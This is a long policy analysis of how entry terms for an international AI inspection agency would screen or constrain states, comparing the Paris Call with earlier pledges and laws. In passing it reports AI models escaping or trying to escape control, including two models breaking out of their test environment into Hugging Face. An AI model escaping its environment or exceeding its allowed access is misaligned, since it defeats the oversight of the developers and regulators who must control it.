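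Finally, a powerful state may find it harder to dismiss a rule that many states support. Johnston concluded that social pressure helped bring China into the nuclear test ban, and much of that pressure came from states that had no weapons to test. But broad support isn't always enough, since the United States has not joined the International Criminal Court even though more than 120 states have. Broad support probably helps most when a frontier government is already divided about joining and cares how other states see it.

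### Terms that other states would notice

Founders who want membership to require more of states without frontier developers can add duties that apply below the training threshold or to other activities. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights already does this. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), each party must apply the convention to AI systems that its public authorities use, or that private companies use on their behalf. A country with no AI developers still has duties if its benefits office buys AI software to assess claims. Each party must also declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will address the risks from other private uses of AI.

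That convention protects people from misuse of AI, and its duties would do little to control frontier training. Four other terms are more relevant to that purpose.

| Term | States outside the frontier that would feel it | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Manufacturers, and countries through which traders resell chips | Sales, customs officers' time, and perhaps good relations with a large customer |
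| Reports on large data centres | The 32 or so countries that host AI data centres, and any that plan to | Some commercial secrecy, and the expense of a law and a regulator |
| Access for inspectors | The same hosts, plus others if inspectors can visit undeclared sites | Some control over who enters sensitive facilities |
| Membership dues | All of them | Money, in proportion to the formula the founders choose |

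Export checks would probably cost the most, and the burden would fall on states whose cooperation matters. A trading hub that profits from reselling chips to buyers who evade the rules would lose that business, while a hub that already polices such sales would lose much less. The checks could therefore separate willing hubs from unwilling ones. They would also constrain any unwilling hub that joined anyway, provided somebody verified them.

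Data-centre reporting affects more states than a training threshold does, and the agency could use it to see where a large run might take place. Operators would have to disclose how many chips they have and which customers rent large numbers of them. Many governments have no power to demand this information, so they would need to pass a law first. Founders could make passing that law a condition of entry, as WTO members often do with trade laws, and check the law before admitting the state.

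Dues are a much weaker test. The UN's formula for sharing its budget sets a minimum contribution of 0.001%. Under the same formula, the poorest members of an AI agency with a $200 million annual budget would pay $2,000 a year. An equal fee for every member, say $1 million, would deter poor governments rather than those unwilling to comply. Dues can fund inspectors, and paying them may show that a government values membership, but paying them is little evidence that it would enforce a rule against a company it wanted to attract.

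Founders also have to avoid imposing work that serves no purpose. A country without a large data centre doesn't need a team of AI inspectors, and requiring one would again keep out states that are willing to join but too poor to comply. From the 1970s, the IAEA let members with very little nuclear material sign a protocol that suspended most of the usual safeguards, so membership required little of them. In 2005 its board decided that this left too much unchecked and revised the standard protocol. Under the revised version, these states must report what material they have, accept inspections if the agency asks, and notify it as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. An AI agency could require the same of a state with no large data centres. The requirements would be light at entry and would grow if the state began to build one.

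## AI entry terms that match what the founders already do

Most states can count on a training threshold to exempt them, but a state with leading AI companies can't. If it helps write an agency's terms, though, it can match them to what its companies already do. It then joins without changing anything, while a later entrant with different practices has to make all the changes the terms require.

Founders can match entry terms to what they already do by choosing which subjects to regulate as well as how strictly. Suppose state A is founding an agency. Its companies score 8 out of 10 for testing their models and 3 for protecting them from theft. Companies in state B, which may join later, score 4 and 7. The table shows how many points each state would have to add under three drafts of the entry terms.

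| Minimum scores | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing 8, security 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing 6, security 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Testing 8, security 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A will prefer the first draft, and can present it as strict because neither state tests more thoroughly than the draft requires. The United States took a similar position in the acid rain negotiations described earlier, when it argued for technology it had already largely installed. B must change its conduct to join, and is screened out if it refuses. A complies perfectly in both cases, but the treaty effect on A is zero if A would have kept up its testing outside the agency.

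### How founders write such terms

The easiest way for founders to write terms they already meet is to include a vague qualifier. If members must admit inspectors "where appropriate", each founder can go on admitting them as often as before. A later entrant may have to do more under the same wording, because existing members examine its application and can delay it until they are satisfied, while the founders faced no such examination.

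Another device is grandfathering, which exempts old conduct from a new rule. The EU did this temporarily when it required machine-readable marks on AI output. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to add them to the output of systems on the market before 2 August, while newer systems needed them from the start, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Four months is enough to adapt a product, but a permanent exemption for models already trained would reward the companies that had trained the most.

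Founders can also set a threshold just above what they already do. If their largest training run used 8 × 10²⁶ operations, they could require inspections only for runs above 10²⁷. A cut-off date protects them for longer, because training runs keep growing towards the threshold, while a state that missed the date can never qualify.

Finally, a government can propose its own law as the international standard. Companies that already obey it then have nothing to change. These can include foreign companies, since a law like the EU's AI Act also covers foreign firms that sell in Europe. If an agency copied the Act, an American company with European customers might have little to change, while one that had never sold in Europe would have to meet the Act's requirements for the first time.

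### Founders' advantages in older treaties

The IMF let members keep existing payment restrictions under Article XIV of its founding treaty, the transitional arrangement described earlier. The United States, one of the treaty's main authors, already left current payments free when it accepted the stricter Article VIII in 1946, so that article required little of it. Article XIV made membership acceptable to governments that still rationed foreign currency. It favoured old restrictions over new ones, but it did not favour founders, because later entrants could use it too.

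The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify had all done so by the end of 1964. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could have joined only by giving up its weapons option. The five did promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but set no deadline.

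The WTO asked more of some later entrants than of its original members. When China joined in 2001, it promised to abolish export taxes on all but a list of products. Original members made no such general promise. China later taxed exports of rare earths and other raw materials, and the United States and the European Union won cases against it for doing so. Meanwhile, the WTO agreement still exempts a 1920 American law that reserves shipping between American ports for ships built in the United States.

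### What signers of the Paris Call already did

No inspecting AI agency has published entry terms, but founders might start from a text like the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November 2026. So did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The next day, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI.

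Macron's Paris Call is a voluntary declaration with no entry conditions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the signers set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Governments there could still start from the Call's wording, which the Paris signers have already accepted.

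Five of the ten companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies that agreed to publish safety frameworks, test their models for severe risks, and report publicly on what the models can and can't do.

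Companies that sell in Europe also have legal duties under the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the Act's safety and security rules. The European Commission explains that the code is voluntary and that its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it in 2025.

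The EU code requires developers to use independent external evaluators and report serious incidents to the Commission and national authorities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They can skip external evaluation only if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also submit a safety report before release, assign oversight roles and protect whistleblowers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises.

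Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

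The table sets the main promises in the Paris Call beside these earlier duties and pledges.

| Promise in the Paris Call | What signers already did or had promised | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Seoul signers had promised to report capabilities and limitations | No change |
| Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate | The EU code requires it, with two exemptions | No change |
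| Signers comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Companies already had to obey binding standards, and many countries have none | No change |
| Developers work on governance with clear roles, adequate resources and independent oversight | Seoul signers had promised roles and resources, and the EU code requires oversight roles | No change |
| Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Recognising a need requires no new law | No change |
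| Signers publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Companies chose their own formats | Some change |
| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation | The Commission already runs a confidential reporting tool for the EU | Some change, mainly outside the EU |
| Developers have mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use | Seoul signers had promised to halt development in extreme cases, but had not specified a mechanism | Unclear |
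| Signers create a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Companies had their own frameworks, and the EU had its code | Unclear |
| Signers share information about serious incidents | The EU code requires reports to authorities, and OpenAI had published some cases | Unclear |

Half of the ten rows show no change, and only two show some. The rows compare the Call with earlier promises and laws, but companies don't always keep their promises. A signer that had neglected its Seoul pledge might take it more seriously the second time. The Call might also change more for companies that had made fewer earlier promises, such as the AI video company Synthesia, but its most specific duties fall only on developers of frontier models.

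The clause on independent evaluation is the clearest example of a term that matches what the founders already do. Developers promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this promise by carrying on as before. The clause is also weaker than the EU code, which requires a company to have a specific reason for going without an outside evaluator.

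Five of the six governments that signed at the launch in Paris had supported a September call for tougher oversight seven weeks earlier. The exception was France, the host. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the September call asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The governments asked for more when the companies didn't have to agree. The Paris wording may have been softer because companies were now signing too, or because France preferred it that way.

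The Call is also weaker than the Seoul pledge in one respect. The Seoul signers agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The Paris signers mention the Seoul pledge as groundwork and agree to build a way to stop a model, but they don't repeat the Seoul promise or agree on when they would stop one.

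The effect of the shutdown promise is unclear, partly because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop it in some sense, and the Call sets no time limit or test. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which leaves out copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

The promise on incidents is just as hard to judge. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six new cases from the previous year in which its models had escaped control or tried to, according to Demokraatti's *Kuningaskin huolestui* (2026). The Call's signers commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but in the detailed text they only recognise the value of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A mechanism that sent reports directly between rival companies or between governments would be a real change.

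Even the signers' agreement on verification appears in only some versions of the text. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format is the promise most likely to change how companies behave. Outsiders could compare companies' results and notice if one stopped testing for a danger it used to report. But each signer can still decide which findings are sensitive, and the promise has no deadline.

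### Why existing practice may be worth writing down

The main defence of entry terms that match what the founders already do is that membership can stop them from lowering their standards later. Suppose a company spends eight weeks testing each new model, and competition would soon have cut this to three. If a treaty requires eight weeks and the company complies, comparing its conduct before and after joining will show no change, even though the treaty preserves five weeks of testing per model.

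This defence works only if the term stays fixed at the level the founders set. A duty to test for eight weeks prevents companies from cutting testing to three, but a duty to test in line with existing practices may not, because three weeks becomes the existing practice once every company adopts it. The evaluation clause in the Paris Call has this weakness unless readers take "existing" to mean practice on 9 November 2026, and the text does not record what that practice was.

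Writing down a practice can also make it easier to check. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. If a rule names who must receive a report and by when, a company can't substitute a blog post. But OpenAI had already signed the EU code, which includes a reporting duty, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. A written duty may only help others recognise a failure, not prevent it.

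Supporters also see current practice as a minimum that members can raise later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape what other countries expect of developers. The ozone agreements began with light obligations and became much stricter. The older treaties described above are less encouraging, because the states with most to give up could carry on as before without breaking a rule. Some IMF members kept their transitional restrictions for decades, and the five nuclear powers still have their weapons.

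### Whether written pledges have prevented a retreat

AI companies have had trouble keeping voluntary commitments. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

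Two of the companies that signed both the Seoul pledge and the Paris Call have since weakened their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards its models need, so that it could adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

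The Seoul pledge was in force when both companies made these changes, but it probably didn't forbid them. Each company sets its own risk thresholds under the pledge, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it explains the changes publicly. To prevent the retreat, the pledge would have needed fixed safeguards and someone outside the company to judge whether they were in place. Even then, a company under enough pressure might have broken it openly, since there was no penalty.

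Both companies cited competitors' conduct as a reason for flexibility, which is the best argument for putting such terms in a treaty. If one fixed rule bound every leading developer, OpenAI would have less need for an exception and Anthropic's argument against stopping alone would no longer apply. The Paris Call can't provide that assurance without Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Google has since joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, but these pledges are also voluntary.

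Binding law is harder to escape because a company can't rewrite it, but legislators can. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, as 高 reports. It did not postpone the rules for the most advanced models. A treaty might have made such delays harder, because other members would have had to agree. So there is a good case for codifying existing practice in fixed terms that competitors also accept, but little evidence that codifying it helps in a pledge each signer can reinterpret.

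### How to find founder-matched terms in a draft

Someone reading a draft treaty can look for these terms in six steps.

1. List every duty separately, with the party that has to act and what it must do. Set aside clauses in which members only "recognise", "acknowledge" or "explore" something.
2. Record what each founder and each likely entrant was doing before negotiations began, so that anticipatory compliance doesn't pass for existing practice. Include home laws and earlier pledges, but check whether the founder was keeping them.
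3. Work out how much each state would have to change to meet each duty. If the founders' column is mostly zeros and the entrants' column isn't, the founders have matched the terms to their own practice. Look as well for subjects on which the founders do badly and the draft has no duty at all.
4. Delete the qualifiers and compare the two versions. Without its qualifiers, the evaluation clause in the Paris Call would require developers to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. If the shorter version would make a founder do something new, the qualifiers are protecting it.
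5. Move each date and threshold slightly. If a cut-off one year earlier or a threshold 20% lower would bring a founder under a duty, ask the drafters what technical reason they have for the figure they chose.
6. Suppose that a founder weakens its practice or repeals its home law a year after joining. If it would then be in breach, the term could prevent a retreat even though it required no change at entry. If it would still comply, the founder has promised nothing, and the drafters should replace the reference to existing practice with a fixed standard.

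## Who would join an AI agency as its terms rise, and how to tell whether they changed

A government can read a draft treaty and work out what it would have to change. Whether it then joins depends on what it would gain and who else has joined. Without a draft treaty for an agency to inspect AI, we can only infer who would join from older treaties and the events of 2026.

Three packages of terms span most current proposals. A declaration would commit members to keep AI safe and under human control, but nobody would check whether they did. A testing package would require each member, before joining, to pass a law making developers report large training runs and serious incidents and let outside evaluators test their most capable models before release. The law would also make data centre operators report how many chips they run. An inspection package would add inspectors with access to data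 centres and a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train one model.

### What governments and OpenAI proposed in 2026

The UN Secretary-General's call for a framework within a year is closest to the testing package. Speaking in Barbados at the close of an AI safety summit, Guterres asked for common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply the rules alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His list includes no ceiling on training or entry conditions. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he had warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will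 inherit the deadline.

OpenAI's aims are closer to the inspection package. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a global body that might include China and could resemble the IAEA, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June its chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts (Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*, 2026). One goal would be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. They did not specify who could join or what a member would have to do before joining.

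Later statements supplied some of the missing detail. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, called for common measurements, shared rules for reporting incidents, and American leadership. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

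Such a limit would restrict OpenAI too, so the proposal isn't only a way to burden rivals. But OpenAI can't admit inspectors on behalf of the United States, and the company would probably help write the terms. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements.

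The American and Chinese governments have discussed something much narrower. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced the first dialogue in September, Roytburg reports, and the United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

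The presidents' Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Both governments then said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and talk again in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). An incident channel requires little of either side, and each has its own reasons to want one. The talks show that the two governments can agree on something modest, but not that either would admit inspectors.

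### Who would probably join

The table gives a prediction for each group of states, based on reasoning alone. The predictions assume that current leaders stay in office and that the agency offers no special reward for joining.

| | Declaration | Testing package | Inspection package |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses a UN text but might sign a short one with China; no change in conduct | Stays out | Stays out unless China accepts the same ceiling and inspectors can check it; large change if it joins |
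| China | Joins; no change | Joins if Chinese institutions run the tests; small change | Stays out of any ceiling that preserves an American lead; large change if it joins |
| Chip producers and data centre hosts | Most join; no change | Most join and pass reporting laws to do so; moderate change | Most wait for the United States; large change for the few that join |
| All other states | Nearly all join; no change | Many join if the agency pays for the work; small change, since they have few models to test | Many join; almost no change, since they have nothing to limit |

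The current American government prefers voluntary commitments from companies to mandatory rules. In September Trump gathered leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). OpenAI is lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements instead. If Congress passed them, the United States would find the testing package much easier to accept, but accepting it would also require fewer changes.

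China could easily sign a declaration, since Xi already says that AI should remain under human control. Outside testing would also be a fairly light burden once a Chinese company had released a model's weights, because anyone can then download and test it. Letting foreigners test a model before release is harder to accept, hence the prediction that China would insist on its own testers. If there were a ceiling on the computing power used for training and American companies had already trained models just below it, Chinese companies could catch up but could never overtake them by using more computing power. If American companies had already trained models above the ceiling and could keep them, it would lock in their lead.

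States that produce chips or host data centres have less freedom to join than their role in the supply chain suggests. The Netherlands has called for tougher oversight, but it would take a risk by limiting ASML's sales if Washington opposed the agency. A Gulf state that admitted inspectors to an American company's data centre might lose the next one to a neighbour. These states might act together if several large customers asked them to, so this row is the least certain.

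Most other states have little reason to refuse any of the packages, but they may object to how members enforce them. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led WAICO, whose terms are light, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. If the inspection package barred chip sales to outsiders, some of these governments would join to keep buying chips, and others would see the members as a cartel.

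### Where the rival explanations disagree

Downs and colleagues would expect nearly every state to join the declaration and comply with it, but they would expect it to have no effect. Simmons and Hopkins would have little reason to disagree, because nobody could recognise a breach. Those who believe that membership itself changes states would care more about the meetings that follow the declaration than about its text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a sequence of this kind to the Security Council. Governments would start with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build a global alert system and ways to verify each other's commitments.

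The views differ most over the testing package. If a frontier state joined, Downs and colleagues would suspect that its companies already ran the tests. Simmons and Hopkins would reply that the promise gives investors, courts and campaigners something specific to point to when a company wants to cut its testing short. Both could be right about the same state at different times. On the signalling view, joining shows that a state is willing only if testing burdens unwilling states more than willing ones, and it may not. A government with a secret military programme could open its commercial models to testers and give up nothing that mattered to it.

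Access for inspectors would be a better signal, because a government with a hidden data centre has the most to fear from inspections. But a ceiling on training creates the strongest temptation to cheat, since a state that secretly exceeded it might gain a lead its rivals couldn't close. Downs and colleagues would therefore expect frontier states to reject the inspection package, or to set the ceiling so high that nobody planned to reach it. On the constraining view, a state might still accept a lower ceiling, and even close facilities before entry, if membership were valuable enough.

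### What membership would have to be worth

The best-known proposal for making membership valuable uses access to markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, if their regulation of AI met international standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

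A state that sells AI abroad should join on this account alone if

share of its foreign AI sales that go to members > yearly cost of meeting the terms ÷ yearly profit from foreign AI sales

Take a state whose companies make a profit of 50 a year from selling AI abroad. If the testing package costs it 5 a year, it gains by joining once members buy more than 10% of those exports. If the inspection package costs it 60, no import ban is enough, because joining would cost more than all its foreign profit. But if the state's main competitor accepted the same ceiling, the state would lose less business to it, and the cost might fall to 20. A ban covering more than 40% of its exports would then be enough.

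Certification has an advantage over the WTO's entry terms because an organisation that can withdraw a certificate keeps some leverage over a state after certifying it. WTO members have less leverage over a state once they have admitted it. This part of the proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

The main weakness of an import ban is that the importing states lose the banned products. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American models would hurt itself badly by banning them. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could itself require a state to enforce the import and export rules. That would stop members from leaving enforcement to others, but it would make joining less attractive to states that buy most of their AI from abroad. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether the designer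 of a car had used an uncertified model, so the ban looks more practical for AI services than for goods designed with AI.

Political support for such conditions is growing. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to access markets, allAfrica reports. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. Since many of its promises restate what signers already did, that condition would be fairly easy to meet. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a more specific condition of sale, that the buyer be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Small states have no frontier companies to regulate, but as customers they could make that demand together.

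In July Altman proposed a different reward: an American-led forum that would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Washington can withhold access. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign use briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. But that order also gives other governments reason to doubt that access would last, and many can use open Chinese models instead. Hugging Face used them to defend itself against OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on closed American models blocked its attempts to use those for defence.

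Access to American chips might attract China, but access to American models would do little because China trains its own. Roytburg lists looser American export controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, American chips will become less valuable to China every year. Chips would also help China do the training that the agency wants to limit. Members could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in instalments, each after inspectors had confirmed where the previous batch was.

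The most valuable thing an agency could offer the United States is probably verified restraint by China, which no third state can supply. The inspection package therefore depends on a bargain between the two governments. Other members could make that bargain more attractive by offering markets or sites, but they could hardly replace it.

### Recording what states do before the talks begin

To judge an agency's effect later, researchers would need a record of earlier practice, which also helps to expose terms that match what the founders already do. For each developer that the terms might affect, the record should include how long the developer tests a model, what access outside evaluators get, which incidents it reports and to whom, the size of its largest training run, and what would make it stop a run. For governments, the record should include laws in force, bills before parliament, and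 the money and staff of any regulator.

The date of the record matters because practice changes quickly. Lehane reports that OpenAI began monitoring everything its Astra model does in a task, including its written reasoning, and required a safety evaluation before wider use inside the company. If a treaty required both from 2028, a researcher who compared practice then with practice in January 2026 would credit the treaty with safeguards that OpenAI had adopted two years earlier. OpenAI might have adopted them partly because it expected rules to follow, though its models' behaviour is a more likely reason. Researchers should therefore record practice at several dates, starting before governments propose specific terms.

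Even a good record can't show what each developer would have done next without an agency. Researchers could ask independent forecasters to predict this before the negotiations. The forecasters will often be wrong, but they can't adjust their predictions to fit the result.

Progress in AI also changes what a term requires. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a ceiling set today will, in three years, allow models as capable as those that need eight times as much computing power now. Every member could comply while the ceiling restricted them less each year. 1,000 hours of outside testing may also reveal less about a model that can work alone for days than they did about its predecessor. The record should state which dangers the tests could detect as well as how long they took.

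Secrecy distorts comparisons of practice before and after entry, in both directions. A developer that tests for six weeks might report only three before the talks, then get credit for adding five when it meets a requirement of eight, though it added only two. Governments have an incentive to understate current practice if members reward reform, and to overstate it if members reward a good record. If outsiders knew of two incidents before entry and learn of 12 afterwards, developers may just be disclosing more of them.

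Each developer could give an independent keeper a digital fingerprint of its testing records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the files. Years later, researchers could open the files and confirm that nobody had changed them. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the records were accurate when they were made, so the keeper would also need to interview staff and check a sample of the records against the computers' logs.

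An agency may be unable to verify some conduct. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify, because leading developers are secretive and AI spreads quickly into other systems. This is a strong objection to a ban on particular uses, but a weaker one to a limit on the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

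### Dates, routes and comparisons

Researchers should date a state's application, each of its reforms and its entry separately, because much can happen between application and entry, as it did in the WTO cases. Suppose a government publishes a bill in February 2027 that requires two weeks of outside testing. The agency announces its terms in June, and the government applies in September. Members question the bill, and the version passed into law in March 2028 requires eight weeks. The state enters in January 2029. A researcher who compared only 2027 with 2029 would credit the agency with all eight weeks, although the government had planned two of them before it knew the terms. The other six are the best estimate of what the terms added.

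Early entrants are likely to include the most willing states, so comparing them with late entrants gives some evidence about selection. If early entrants had to change little and late entrants had to change a lot, the terms probably screened at first and constrained later, perhaps because membership had become more valuable. Researchers could test that explanation when a large market joins and starts to enforce an import ban. The outsiders that sell the most AI there have the strongest new reason to reform. If they reform faster than similar outsiders with few sales there, the incentive probably caused the difference. This test would be less clear for the European Union, since companies that sell in Europe already have duties under the AI Act.

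An agency might also offer an easy route, with associate membership for states that sign a declaration, and a strict one for states that accept testing. States that chose the strict route would already differ from the rest, so comparing the two groups would be fairer if a rule assigned the route by something a state couldn't quickly change, such as the capacity of its data centres a year before the talks began. States just above and just below the cutoff would then be much alike. But only about 32 countries host AI data centres, so few would be close to the cutoff.

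Comparisons inside a company offer more observations. If the testing package covers only models above a threshold, researchers can track models on both sides of it. Suppose a company tests large models for four weeks and smaller ones for three before entry, and for eight and five weeks afterwards. Testing time rises by two weeks more for the large models than for the smaller ones. This difference understates the effect of the terms if the company used its new testing team for both. The comparison could also mislead if developers started to train models just below the threshold to avoid the tests, though that would itself show that the terms had changed their conduct.

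None of this will produce convincing statistical evidence about frontier states. If one state joined the agency and one stayed out, the member would improve more half the time even if membership had no effect. With three members and three non-members, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that every member improved more than every non-member if membership had no effect, which just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. There are currently fewer than six frontier states, and they watch and copy one another, so their changes aren't independent.

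### What would count as evidence in a single case

Researchers will therefore have to rely on detailed evidence about particular decisions. The most useful evidence will come from moments when a state's wishes conflict with the terms, such as after a change of government or when a rival releases a much stronger model.

| Event | Points to screening | Points to constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A government passes a testing law before entry | Officials had drafted and funded it before anyone proposed the terms | Officials had opposed it and gave way after members insisted |
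| A developer delays a model to finish the required tests | It had delayed models for similar reasons outside the agency | It wanted to go ahead and was losing customers, but the regulator refused permission |
| A new government takes office | It shares its predecessor's aims and keeps the rules | It campaigned against the rules but keeps them because it would lose markets or chips |
| A frontier state refuses to join | It objects to a term that would stop something it plans to do | It later drops the plan in order to enter |

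The second row is harder to apply than it looks. According to Roytburg, Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If OpenAI delayed a model after the United States joined an agency, the delay alone would be weak evidence that membership caused it. A similar delay by a developer that had always refused to slow down would be stronger evidence, especially if internal messages showed that its managers had wanted to release the model.

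A change of president would be a clear test of whether membership constrains the United States. If the country joined before the current presidential term ends in January 2029, researchers could see whether the next administration kept the rules. If that administration withdrew or stopped admitting inspectors, the earlier compliance probably depended on the preferences of the government that joined, although the agency might still have changed American conduct for a few years.

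A breach can also help distinguish screening from constraint. If inspectors found an undeclared training run, the terms would have failed to screen out a government that didn't intend to comply. Whether they constrained it would depend on what it did next. If the government shut down the run and accepted closer inspection when it could have left, membership would have changed its conduct. If it moved the work to a better hidden site, inspection would have changed only where the training took place.

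Ministries and companies hold much of this evidence and have good reasons to keep it private. Founders could get some of it through the entry procedure. The WTO's written questions and answers made it possible to trace how Comoros gave up its rice monopoly, and an AI agency could require the same kind of exchange. Applicants would state their current practice, members would list the changes they wanted, and both would agree to publish everything except security details after a fixed number of years.
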